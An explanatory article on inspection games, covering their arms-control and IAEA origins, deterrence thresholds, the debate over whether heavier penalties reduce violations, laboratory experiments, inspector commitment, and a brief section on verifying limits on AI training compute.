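# Inspection games and the allocation of limited verification effort

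## What an inspection game is and where the theory came from

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows a rule it might gain by breaking. The inspector never has enough people, instruments or time to check everywhere. For example, an inspector might be able to visit only three of ten plants each year in a state that has promised not to produce a certain chemical. If the inspector visits the same three every year, the state can safely use any of the other seven. A fixed rotation is not much better, because the state can work out which plants are due. If the inspector instead chooses three plants by lot each year, the state faces a 30% chance of a visit wherever it produces the chemical.

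Game theorists call the party that checks the inspector and the other party the inspectee. A violation is a deliberate, hidden breach of the agreement by the inspectee. Drawing plants by lot is an example of a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the state has decided to cheat at one plant and also picks that plant by lot. Then the inspector has a 30% chance of inspecting that plant whichever three it chooses, and the state faces the same 30% risk whichever plant it chooses. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, and a pair of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium. Whether the state would do better not to cheat at all depends on what it stands to win and lose, which this example leaves out.

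An inspector who visits the right plant can still miss the violation. The non-detection probability, β, is the chance that an inspection, test or sample misses a violation that is there. If β is 0.2, the inspector's overall chance of finding the violation, the detection probability P, drops from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies the peaceful use of nuclear material, similarly combines the chance of picking a falsified item with the chance of recognizing it as falsified in its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022). The false-alarm probability, α, is the chance that a test signals a violation when there is none. The IAEA generally keeps it small, at 1% for instance, because its staff have to investigate the alarms. At 1%, an honest state that undergoes 500 independent tests a year can still expect about five false alarms.

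Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from quality control, such as a factory sampling its own light bulbs, where defects arise by chance and no adversary acts strategically. The factory can use last year's faults to predict where this year's are likely to occur, but an inspectee who knows where the inspector looked last year will commit the violation somewhere else. Avenhaus and Krieger also exclude search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine in wartime. The submarine hides on purpose, but it breaks no rule by hiding, and the destroyer's captain is not trying to induce compliance. An inspector, by contrast, would consider a year without violations a complete success. Avenhaus and Krieger make an exception for one model from reliability engineering, in which the analyst pessimistically assumes that a machine will fail at the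 worst possible moment.

Officials and political scientists have often objected to the starting assumption that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, answers that the model needs this assumption to show that a state will comply, because showing this requires working out what the state would get by not complying and finding that it would be no better off. That seems logically right, although it does not settle whether the payoffs analysts assign resemble those of any actual government.

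### From test bans to nuclear safeguards

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s, when a nuclear test ban was in prospect. Underground explosions shake the ground much as small earthquakes do, so inspectors might face many suspicious tremors under a treaty that let them visit only a few. Dresher (1962) modeled this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The inspector has a fixed number of checks for a longer series of events, such as tremors or weapons coming off an assembly line, and must allow for possible tampering with the series by the other side. Avenhaus and Krieger consider Dresher's model probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

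Dresher assumed that whatever one side wins, the other loses. This assumption fits arms control badly, since a detected violation may leave both sides worse off than if there had been no violation. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption and added an asymmetry between the players. The inspector can announce a randomized plan in advance, but the inspectee has already promised to comply, so announcing a comparable plan would mean openly threatening to break its word.

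The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, gave the theory a new subject. It obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's name for its verification measures, on all their peaceful nuclear material. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe how the mathematics changed between about 1968 and 1985. The test-ban studies had paid little attention to measurement error, but analysts of nuclear plants had to account for it, because measurements of plutonium handled as powder or solution almost never match a plant's books exactly. An inspector who finds two kilograms missing has to decide whether the measurements are wrong or the state has diverted the material. From 1985 the challenges came from treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and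 chemical weapons, and from the perceived failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea.

A small group of researchers meanwhile built these separate studies into a general theory. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treated inspection as a statistical test in which the inspectee may have manipulated the data. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, asked how an inspector should divide a fixed stock of personnel, equipment or time among several inspectees, and how much would be needed to deter all of them. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended Dresher's model to an inspectee who violates repeatedly, for instance by stealing nuclear material in instalments until there is enough for a bomb. Avenhaus and Krieger classified the models that deal with timing by their assumptions and found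 36 possible types, some of which nobody had analysed by 2020.

Analysts have since applied inspection games to tax audits, fare dodging, pollution and homeland security. Practitioners have been slower to use them. Many papers model smugglers who try to cross a strait past customs boats, but Avenhaus and Krieger found no published case of a customs service using this work. They also think that verifiers of treaties other than the NPT have underused the models about timing. Theorists have taken more of their problems from the IAEA's work than from any other source, so much of the literature uses the agency's vocabulary.

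### What the IAEA tries to detect, and how

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model for NPT safeguards agreements in April 1971. The model's objective, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote in full, is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence of such diversion "by the risk of early detection".

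A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values, which allow for processing losses, are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that people often mistake these figures for the minimum a bomb requires, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore adds that the figures are hard to change because the IAEA aims to inspect often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is chronically short of money. Its budget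 therefore partly determines the size of the violation that inspectors try to catch.

Whether detection is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts, which the IAEA estimates at seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that it rises with the ability to detect. Inspection games do quantify deterrence, but they need more information to do so. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that an analyst who assumes the inspectee will cheat can find the best plan for early detection from technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To determine whether the inspectee will cheat, the analyst must also estimate what it would gain if it succeeded and lose if it failed, and those are political judgments.

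Verification starts with the state's declaration of its nuclear facilities, their design, and how much material each one holds, receives and ships. Material accountancy tracks the stock in a plant, or part of one, like the balance of a bank account. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the expected stock. The operator periodically measures the actual stock, and the difference is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 810 kg. Its books show 40 kg. If the operator measures 36 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for, but this need not mean that anyone took them. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) when it closes the balance. On 800 kg that comes to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

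Accountancy also depends on honest records, which is why inspectors go to the site. If a state removes 8 kg and truthfully reports the smaller stock, the balance has a gap that a statistical test may detect. If it removes the 8 kg and leaves the records unchanged, the balance shows no gap. Inspectors can then discover the theft only by measuring the containers the material came from and comparing the results with the declared figures. They cannot measure every container, so they draw a sample, and they use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has tampered with material since the last visit.

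These methods check what the state has declared. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to improve its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. Randomly sampling the declared items does little to verify completeness, because the missing items are not on the list.

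### Chips, data centers and FLOP

An agreement that restricted AI work would give inspectors different things to watch. An AI chip is a processor that performs very many multiplications and additions at once. The most common type descends from graphics chips for video games. A data center is a building that houses such chips, often tens of thousands of them, with the power, cooling and network they need to work as one machine. Training creates or improves an AI model. Software gives the model examples or tasks and adjusts its parameters, which can number in the billions or more, a little at a time until the results get better. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. The usual measure of both is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for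 fractions. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

An agreement might allow companies to run existing models but forbid training above some number of FLOP. This is hard to inspect because the same chips can do both. Training and inference consist largely of the same operation, multiplying large tables of numbers, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. Some stretches of training are hard to tell from inference even at close range, because several common methods have the model attempt many tasks before adjusting its parameters according to how it did. Diverting plutonium leaves some container lighter than its label indicates, whereas chips used for a forbidden training run are all still in their racks afterwards. To find out how the computing time was used, an inspector needs records of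 the work, measurements made while it was running, or the means to repeat part of it.

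## Why inspector and inspectee both randomize, and how much inspection deters

The simplest inspection game is played once. The inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate, each without knowing the other's choice. Each party's payoff is a number that measures how good or bad an outcome is for them.

The inspectee gets 0 from legal behaviour, gains d from an undetected violation, and loses b from a detected one. If d is 1 and b is 4, detection hurts the inspectee four times as much as success helps it. Only the ratio of b to d matters, so the analyst can choose any unit.

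The inspector's best outcome is compliance without an inspection, which has a payoff of 0. An undetected violation has a payoff of −1, and a detected violation has a payoff of −a, where a is between 0 and 1. A detected violation still counts as a loss because the inspector's first aim, according to Avenhaus, is to deter violations, and its second is to detect them. Each inspection also lowers the inspector's payoff by c, whatever the inspector finds. If c is 0.02, one undetected violation lowers the payoff as much as 50 inspections do.

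An inspection misses a violation with probability β, so an inspected violator gains d with probability β and loses b with probability 1 − β. This version of the game has no false alarms. The table lists the four outcomes and gives an example with d = 1, b = 4, a = 0.2, c = 0.02 and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Inspectee's payoff | Inspector's payoff | Example (inspectee, inspector) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection, compliance | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
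| No inspection, violation | d | −1 | 1, −1 |
| Inspection, violation | βd − (1 − β)b | −c − β − (1 − β)a | −1.5, −0.62 |
| Inspection, compliance | 0 | −c | 0, −0.02 |

Suppose the inspector does not inspect and the inspectee complies. The inspectee can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by violating. If it does, the inspector can reduce its loss from 1 to 0.62 by inspecting. An inspected violator expects to lose 1.5, so the inspectee goes back to complying. Inspecting now only lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.02, so it stops, and the cycle starts again. In each of the four outcomes, one party would have done better with the other choice. Von Stengel calls such preferences circular, and they leave the game with only one equilibrium, in which both parties choose at random.

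The circle depends on two conditions, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) impose in a slightly different form in *Inspection and crime prevention*. First, a violator certain to be inspected must expect to lose by violating, which requires (1 − β)b > βd. Second, for an inspector certain of a violation, inspecting must be worth its cost, which requires c < (1 − β)(1 − a), or c < 0.4 in the example. If c is higher, the inspector never inspects and the inspectee always violates.

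### The deterrence threshold

Let p be the inspection frequency, the probability that the inspector inspects on a given occasion. The detection probability is then P = p(1 − β). A violator gains d with probability 1 − P and loses b with probability P, so a violation is worth (1 − P)d − Pb on average. Compliance is worth 0. The violation therefore fails to pay when

P = p(1 − β) ≥ d/(d + b).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. At this value the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and above it does better to comply. If the inspectee would lose as much from detection as it would gain from success, the threshold is 50%. It is 20% if the loss is four times the gain, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain. Severe penalties can therefore make up for rare inspections, as the economist Gary Becker argued about crime in 1968.

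With d = 1 and b = 4, the threshold is 0.2. If half of all inspections miss the violation, the inspector has to inspect on 40% of occasions, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

With d = 4 and b = 1, the threshold is 0.8, and the same calculation gives an inspection frequency of 1.6, which is impossible because a frequency cannot exceed 1. Even under constant inspection, a violator would gain 4 half the time and lose 1 half the time, an average gain of 1.5. Inspection therefore cannot deter the inspectee from violating, but it may still be justified because it cuts the inspector's loss from 1 to 0.62 in the example.

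To deter this inspectee, the inspector would need a method that misses at most 20% of violations. Three independent checks per occasion would be enough even if each had a 50% chance of missing the violation, because all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. They would not be enough if all three missed the same violations. Alternatively, whoever sets the penalty could raise b from 1 to 4, and constant inspection would then just reach the threshold.

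The threshold depends only on the inspectee's stakes and the detection probability the inspectee expects. The inspector's costs and motives instead affect whether the inspector will inspect often enough.

### The equilibrium violation rate

Let q be the probability that the inspectee violates. An inspector who stays away expects to lose q, because every violation then goes undetected. An inspector who inspects pays c and still loses 1 for each violation it misses and a for each one it detects, so it expects to lose c + q(β + (1 − β)a). The two losses are equal when

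q = c/((1 − β)(1 − a)).

The inspector stops inspecting if violations are rarer than this, because inspections would then cost more than they save, and always inspects if violations are more common. It is therefore willing to randomize only at exactly this rate. Likewise, the inspectee is willing to randomize only when the detection probability is exactly d/(d + b). Both conditions hold in equilibrium.

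With c = 0.02, a = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the violation rate is 0.02/(0.5 × 0.8), or 5%, even though the inspector inspects on 40% of occasions. For a large group of inspectees, such as taxpayers, q can mean the share who cheat. For a single government, it is more natural to read q as the inspector's uncertainty about what that government will do, because governments rarely decide such matters at random.

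In this formula, the violation rate depends only on the inspector's quantities, not on the inspectee's gain d or penalty b. Cheaper or more accurate inspections lower the rate. If c falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the rate halves to 2.5%. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.2 instead, the rate drops to about 3%, and the inspector needs to inspect on only 25% of occasions.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

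Suppose the penalty rises from b = 4 to b = 9 and nothing else changes. The deterrence threshold falls from 20% to 10%, and the equilibrium inspection frequency falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The violation rate stays at 5%.

The heavier penalty deters violations at first, because a violator would lose 1 on average while the inspector still inspects on 40% of occasions. But an inspector who expects compliance has no reason to inspect, and so cuts back. Once the inspection frequency drops below 20%, the inspectee gains on average by violating again. The parties can settle only where both are indifferent between their options, and the inspector is still indifferent at a violation rate of 5%.

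The inspector spends half as much on inspections, 0.004 per occasion instead of 0.008, but more of the violations go undetected, so its total expected loss is still 0.05.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, treated crime as a game between criminals and the police, and objected to theories in which an offender weighs the gain from a crime against a given risk of punishment. The police choose where to patrol based on how many people speed, so the chance of being caught speeding, unlike the chance of rain, depends on what drivers do. In 1989 Tsebelis had named the mistake of ignoring this dependence the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after a man alone on an island with only nature to deal with.

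Tsebelis's critics proposed other models in which penalties do reduce crime. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, agreed with him that game theory was a better approach than analysing a single decision-maker, but questioned his conclusion that penalties do not affect crime. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered with two richer models. In the first, the police and the public are unsure of each other's payoffs. In the second, they have more than two choices. In both models, penalties again changed what the police did but not the level of crime. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the general pattern in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

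The result holds only if the penalty is already heavy enough that constant inspection would deter violations. If d = 4 and β = 0.5, an inspectee facing a penalty of 1 violates every time. Raising the penalty to 5 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 5%, and further increases have no effect. The inspector must also be free to cut inspections when violations become rare, so the result does not apply to an inspector bound to a frequency announced in advance.

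The result also requires that the penalty not affect the inspector's payoff. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, and the equilibrium violation rate is c/((1 − β)(l + f)), where l is the violator's profit and f the fine. With c = 0.1, β = 0.5 and l = 1, raising the fine from 4 to 9 cuts the violation rate from 4% to 2%. A larger fine increases what the inspector gains by catching a violator, so inspecting remains worthwhile at a lower violation rate.

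International penalties seldom bring in money for whoever imposes them. Trade sanctions, for example, also hurt the countries that stop trading. In the two-by-two game, this harm raises a, the inspector's loss from a detected violation. If a heavier penalty raised a from 0.2 to 0.6 in the earlier example, the equilibrium violation rate would double from 5% to 10%, because the inspector would gain less from detecting a violation.

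### Laboratory experiments

Field data have not settled whether heavier penalties deter. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) cites several studies that found an effect and several that did not. In the field, enforcement often changes along with the law, and researchers can rarely observe how intensively the police were looking. In a laboratory, the experimenter can change the penalty alone and record every inspection. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for this purpose.

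Rauhut and Junker ran two experiments with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. All kept their roles for 30 rounds. In each round the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with one inspector for each inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points for an inspection, which always revealed whether the inspectee had stolen, and received 10 points for detecting a theft.

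The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Thieves kept the 5 stolen points even if caught, so those who were caught lost 1 point overall under the light fine and 20 under the heavy one. The deterrence threshold was therefore 5/6, or 83%, under the light fine and 5/25, or 20%, under the heavy one. Inspecting was worthwhile only if the chance of a theft was at least 50%, so the equilibrium theft rate was 50% under both fines. The first experiment began with the light fine and the second with the heavy one. The table shows the range containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

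| | Equilibrium | Observed, light fine first | Observed, heavy fine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, light fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, heavy fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, light fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, heavy fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The inspectors cut back under the heavy fine, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than the equilibrium requires, and thefts fell as well. The inspectors' small adjustment explains much of the fall in thefts. In the first experiment, they inspected about half the time under the light fine, so a theft gained about 2 points on average. Under the heavy fine, they inspected a little over a third of the time, and a theft lost about 4 points on average, so it made sense for the thieves to steal less.

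Rauhut and Junker drop the assumption of full rationality. They simulated players who judge the other side by their own past experience and whose choices are partly random. Without randomness, the players' average behaviour matched the equilibrium, so the penalty affected only inspections. With about half of each decision left to chance, the simulation came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists.

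That conclusion seems plausible for these participants, but the simulation only weakly supports the exact amount of randomness. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose. The payoffs also make it hard to tell strategy from guesswork, because 50% is both the equilibrium theft rate and the rate coin flips would produce. Each participant had only 15 rounds under each fine, with new partners every time. A professional inspectorate with years of records might adjust its effort more fully, which would bring its behaviour closer to the equilibrium and weaken the effect of the penalty.

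A more recent experiment suggests that enforcers may not cut back at all. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 participants into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points otherwise meant for the German Red Cross. Before that decision, the computer, the enforcer or another participant, depending on the treatment, set a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. The enforcer also chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The potential taker saw the sanction but not the detection probability. A detected taker lost the 1,500 points and paid the sanction, so the deterrence threshold for someone who cared only about money was 1,500/(1,500 + sanction). This is 94% for the lowest sanction, which is higher than any available detection probability, and 44% for the highest.

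Enforcers chose higher detection probabilities when the sanction was higher, the opposite of the equilibrium pattern, but only if a participant had set the sanction deliberately and not if the computer had drawn it at random. The evidence on high sanctions is thin because participants deliberately chose 1,300 points in only 23 groups and 1,900 in four.

The potential takers expected neither pattern. For each possible sanction, Friehe and colleagues asked them what detection probability they thought the enforcer had chosen, and paid them for correct answers. About a third expected detection to become more likely as the sanction rose and about a third less likely, so the average estimate hardly changed. Takings still fell as sanctions rose, because the takers treated the risk of detection as roughly fixed and reacted to the size of the sanction. Tsebelis calls this reasoning a fallacy, but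 it made the sanctions effective.

The experiment by Friehe and colleagues differs from the two-by-two game in two ways. Enforcers earned nothing by detecting a taker, so those who paid for a high detection probability must have cared about the charity or about punishing the taker. Potential takers also did not work out how an enforcer would respond to the sanction. The experiment had only one round, so nobody had a chance to learn. Inspectees who watch the same inspector for years would be more likely to notice if it began to inspect less.

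Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) studied repeated encounters between the parties in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*. An employee chose whether to work or shirk, and an employer chose whether to inspect. Compared with working, shirking earned the employee 15 points more if undetected and 5 points less if detected, so it was worthwhile only if the probability of inspection was below a threshold of 15/20, or 75%. The employer's payoffs happened to give an equilibrium shirking rate of 75% as well.

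Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the equilibrium, but employees shirked only 46% of the time. At that inspection rate shirking still earned about 1 point more than working on average, so many employees passed up a small gain. One possible reason is that the game was repeated, which lets the two sides keep to an understanding, such as few inspections in return for little shirking, because either can end it if the other breaks it. An understanding with no shirking at all cannot hold in this game, because once it breaks down the employee still earns 20 points a round on average, the same as from working, and so loses nothing by shirking. But an arrangement in which the employer tolerates occasional shirking can be an equilibrium if the two sides expect to keep playing for long enough.

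In other treatments the employer could impose an extra sanction after an inspection. Each point the employer spent, up to five, took three points from the employee. In a single round, a selfish employer would never pay for this, so the equilibrium shirking rate is still 75%. If the maximum sanction instead followed every detected case automatically, at the employer's expense, catching a shirker would leave the employer with 5 points, the same as it gets from a shirker it doesn't inspect. In a single round the employer would then have no reason to inspect, and employees would always shirk. Shirking actually fell to 29%, which suggests that employers used the sanction to influence later rounds.

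Rewards reduced shirking at least as much as sanctions did. When employers could add to an employee's earnings after an inspection, again at three points for each point spent, shirking also fell to 29%. It fell to 15% when they could give rewards without inspecting first, whereas sanctions became no more effective when employers could impose them without an inspection. These treatments do not isolate the effect of a heavier penalty, because employers chose whether to punish. But they show that the equilibrium of a single round can poorly predict how parties behave when they expect to deal with each other again, as a treaty inspectorate and a state usually do.

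*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports a related experiment in which fines reduced non-compliance, as the standard theory of that game implies. This is consistent with Tsebelis, because when both parties randomize in a two-by-two game, the violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. A fine can therefore lower the equilibrium violation rate only by changing those payoffs, as in the game where the inspector keeps the fine.

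### A population that imitates

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models players who imitate one another instead of calculating what to do. The model has a population of citizens, who either commit crimes or do not, and a population of inspectors, who either inspect or do not. At each step, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector meet, and so do a second citizen and inspector. A member of the first pair may then copy its counterpart in the second if the counterpart did better, with a probability that increases with the difference.

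In the model with an infinitely large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. Their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium rates, so the penalty still has no effect on average crime, though heavier penalties can make the peaks of crime higher. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group, and that behaviour never returns because nobody is left to copy it from.

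Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, running the simulation 100,000 times for each set of payoffs. At the start of each run, half the citizens committed crimes and half the inspectors inspected. The equilibrium crime rate was 25%. Crime died out in almost every run when the penalty was very heavy. It also died out when the penalty was only slightly larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

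The light penalty works because crime becomes unprofitable only when almost all inspectors inspect. Chance soon removes the few who do not, and the rest keep inspecting forever, even after crime has disappeared and every inspection wastes money. They continue only because the model has no non-inspectors left for them to imitate. A real inspectorate could stop when it noticed that it was finding nothing.

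The effect of the heavy penalty also depends on a modelling choice. Ishikawa and Fontanari turn payoff differences into probabilities by dividing them by the largest difference that can arise in either population. A heavy penalty increases this divisor, so inspectors change their behaviour very slowly, and crime dies out before they lose interest in inspecting. It is hard to see why heavier penalties for offenders should make inspectors learn more slowly. The effect might survive a different rule, but these simulations do not test one.

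When inspectors are extremely few compared with citizens, the penalty again has no effect. The inspectors' behavior changes much faster than the citizens', so the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If fewer than 25% of citizens are criminals, inspectors do better by not inspecting, so they all stop and crime spreads to every citizen. If more than 25% are, all the inspectors start to inspect and crime dies out.

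The model does not assume that each party works out its best reply to the other. That may suit fare dodgers or motorists, who can watch what happens to thousands of others like them. It suits arms control less well, because a treaty has at most a couple of hundred parties, and a government considering a secret violation has few known cases to copy. The model is more useful for showing that the speed of response matters. A heavier penalty reduces violations until inspectors cut back in response, and in Rauhut and Junker's experiments, where participants had money at stake, the inspectors were slow to do so.

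## Announcing the inspection plan and setting the alarm threshold

In the earlier game with d = 1, b = 4 and β = 0.5, the inspector inspects on 40% of occasions, and the inspectee still violates on 5% of them. Now suppose the inspector first announces the probability with which it will inspect and must keep to it. The inspectee hears the announcement and then decides whether to comply. Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership, and Maschler introduced it to the theory of inspections in 1966.

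The inspector announces only the probability of an inspection, not its timing. On each occasion, a random device determines whether the inspector comes. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can check.

### How an announcement produces compliance

If the inspector announces 41%, the detection probability is 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.205, and a violation is worth 0.795 × 1 − 0.205 × 4 = −0.025 to the inspectee on average. Compliance is worth 0, so the inspectee complies every time. If the inspector announces 39%, a violation is worth +0.025 on average, so the inspectee violates every time. The table shows the inspector's loss from each announcement, using the earlier values a = 0.2 and c = 0.02.

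| Inspection probability | Inspectee's best reply | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 39%, announced | Always violates | 0.852 |
| 40%, announced | Complies | 0.008 |
| 50%, announced | Complies | 0.010 |
| 40%, not announced (equilibrium) | Violates 5% of the time | 0.050 |

At exactly 40% the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, so we need a reason to expect it to comply. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what suits the inspector, and noted that the inspector could otherwise get almost the same result by announcing a slightly higher percentage. Later authors, including von Stengel, derive the assumption from the game itself. If the inspectee violated at 40%, the inspector would do better by announcing 40.1%, better still with 40.01%, and so on, so no plan would be best. An equilibrium therefore exists only if the inspectee complies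 at 40%.

The inspector inspects just as often with the announcement as without it, but its expected loss falls from 0.05 to 0.008. Without an announcement, inspections account for 0.008 of the loss and violations for the other 0.042. Those violations make the inspector willing to inspect. An inspector bound to its announced plan must inspect even if it expects no violations, so the violations can disappear. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

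Announcing too low an inspection probability increases the inspector's loss far more than announcing too high a one. Raising the probability from 40% to 50% adds 0.002 to the loss, whereas lowering it to 39% adds more than 0.8. The inspector can only estimate d and b, so it should leave a margin above 40%. If the inspectee would lose 3 from detection instead of 4, the deterrence threshold would be 25%, and only an inspection probability of 50% or more would reach it.

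Heavier penalties help the inspector when it announces its plan, although they left its loss at 0.05 in the game without an announcement. If b rises from 4 to 9, the inspector can announce an inspection rate of 20% instead of 40%. The inspectee still complies, and the inspector spends half as much.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved for a wide class of games that a leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. "At least" matters here, because in some games the leader gains nothing. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that leadership has no effect when one side's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game each side's equilibrium strategy already guarantees its payoff against an opponent who knows the strategy. The inspector gains from leadership in the example because the two sides share an interest in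 avoiding a detected violation, which costs both of them something.

The inspectee would also gain from committing to a strategy first. If it could bind itself to violate on 4.9% of occasions, the inspector would do best never to inspect, and the inspectee's average payoff would be 0.049 instead of 0. But, as Maschler recognized, a state that has signed a treaty can hardly announce plans to violate it.

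### Patrols and other security games

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits first. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output before its rival does. Researchers in physical security have developed a version called the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender has fewer patrols than targets and commits to a probability of covering each target. An attacker learns these probabilities, usually by watching, and attacks where it expects to gain most.

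Suppose one patrol guards two airport terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol splits its time equally, the attacker chooses A and expects to gain 1.5. If the patrol spends 75% of its time at A and 25% at B, the attacker expects to gain 0.75 at either terminal. Spending more time at one terminal would raise the attacker's expected gain at the other, so 0.75 is the lowest the defender can make it.

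In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such a game to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard later adopted related programs.

An attacker who watches an airport for two months learns how often it is actually patrolled without needing an announcement. A state under inspection has far fewer occasions to observe. Over ten occasions, an inspector who keeps to a planned 40% chance of visiting each time makes two visits or fewer about 17% of the time, while one who has secretly cut the chance to 20% does so about 68% of the time. A state that has counted two visits in ten therefore can't confidently tell which inspector it faces, so treaty inspectors need another way to make their plans believable.

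### What holds the inspector to its plan

Once the inspectee complies, every inspection costs 0.02 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip visits. Von Stengel notes that this is why leadership requires commitment power.

Public transport provides an example of this pressure. In 1997 the city treasurer of Munich complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of their cost in fines. Avenhaus replied with a game in which the transport authority's best inspection frequency is the fare divided by the fine, and reported that Munich's actual figures were close to it. He attributed the shortfall partly to habitual fare dodgers who recognized the inspectors in time to avoid them. But fines would also fall if more passengers bought tickets, and if everyone did, the inspectors would collect nothing. Judging inspectors by the fines they collect could therefore lead a treasurer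 to dismiss them when they are successfully deterring fare dodging.

A treaty can take the decision about how often to inspect away from the inspector. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that at the IAEA, the international community agrees on inspection procedures and the frequency of interim inspections, then provides the budget. They therefore leave inspection costs out of the inspector's payoff and treat the number of inspections as fixed. An inspectorate has much less reason to cut inspections if it can't keep the money it saves. However, the governments that pay for the inspections may still want to cut the budget after some years in which no violations are found.

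The size of the budget also depends on how the inspector draws its sample. Suppose it promises each of 100 inspectees a 10% chance of an audit. If it draws separately for each one, it will average ten audits, but it needs money for 16 to be about 98% sure of keeping its promise. If it draws exactly ten names, everyone still faces a 10% chance, and money for ten audits always suffices. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* analyses the harder case in which warning signs, such as something odd in an inspectee's report, help determine who is audited. It looks for the smallest budget that delivers the target probability, because the auditor can't use any extra committed money elsewhere.

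Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall inspection frequency and enforce it with a public randomization device. But a public draw before the inspection date would tell the inspected state whether to expect a visit. Sealed numbers are one way to avoid this. The inspector seals a number from 0 to 99 in an envelope and deposits it with a third party. The state then names its own number openly. Both sides have agreed that the inspector will visit if the last two digits of the sum are below 40. If the inspector's number is 73 and the state's is 58, the sum is 131, which ends in 31, so the inspector visits. The inspector can't steer the result because it sealed its number first, and the state can't predict the result without seeing the sealed number. After the inspection date, the third party opens the envelope, and anyone can check whether the inspector kept to the plan.

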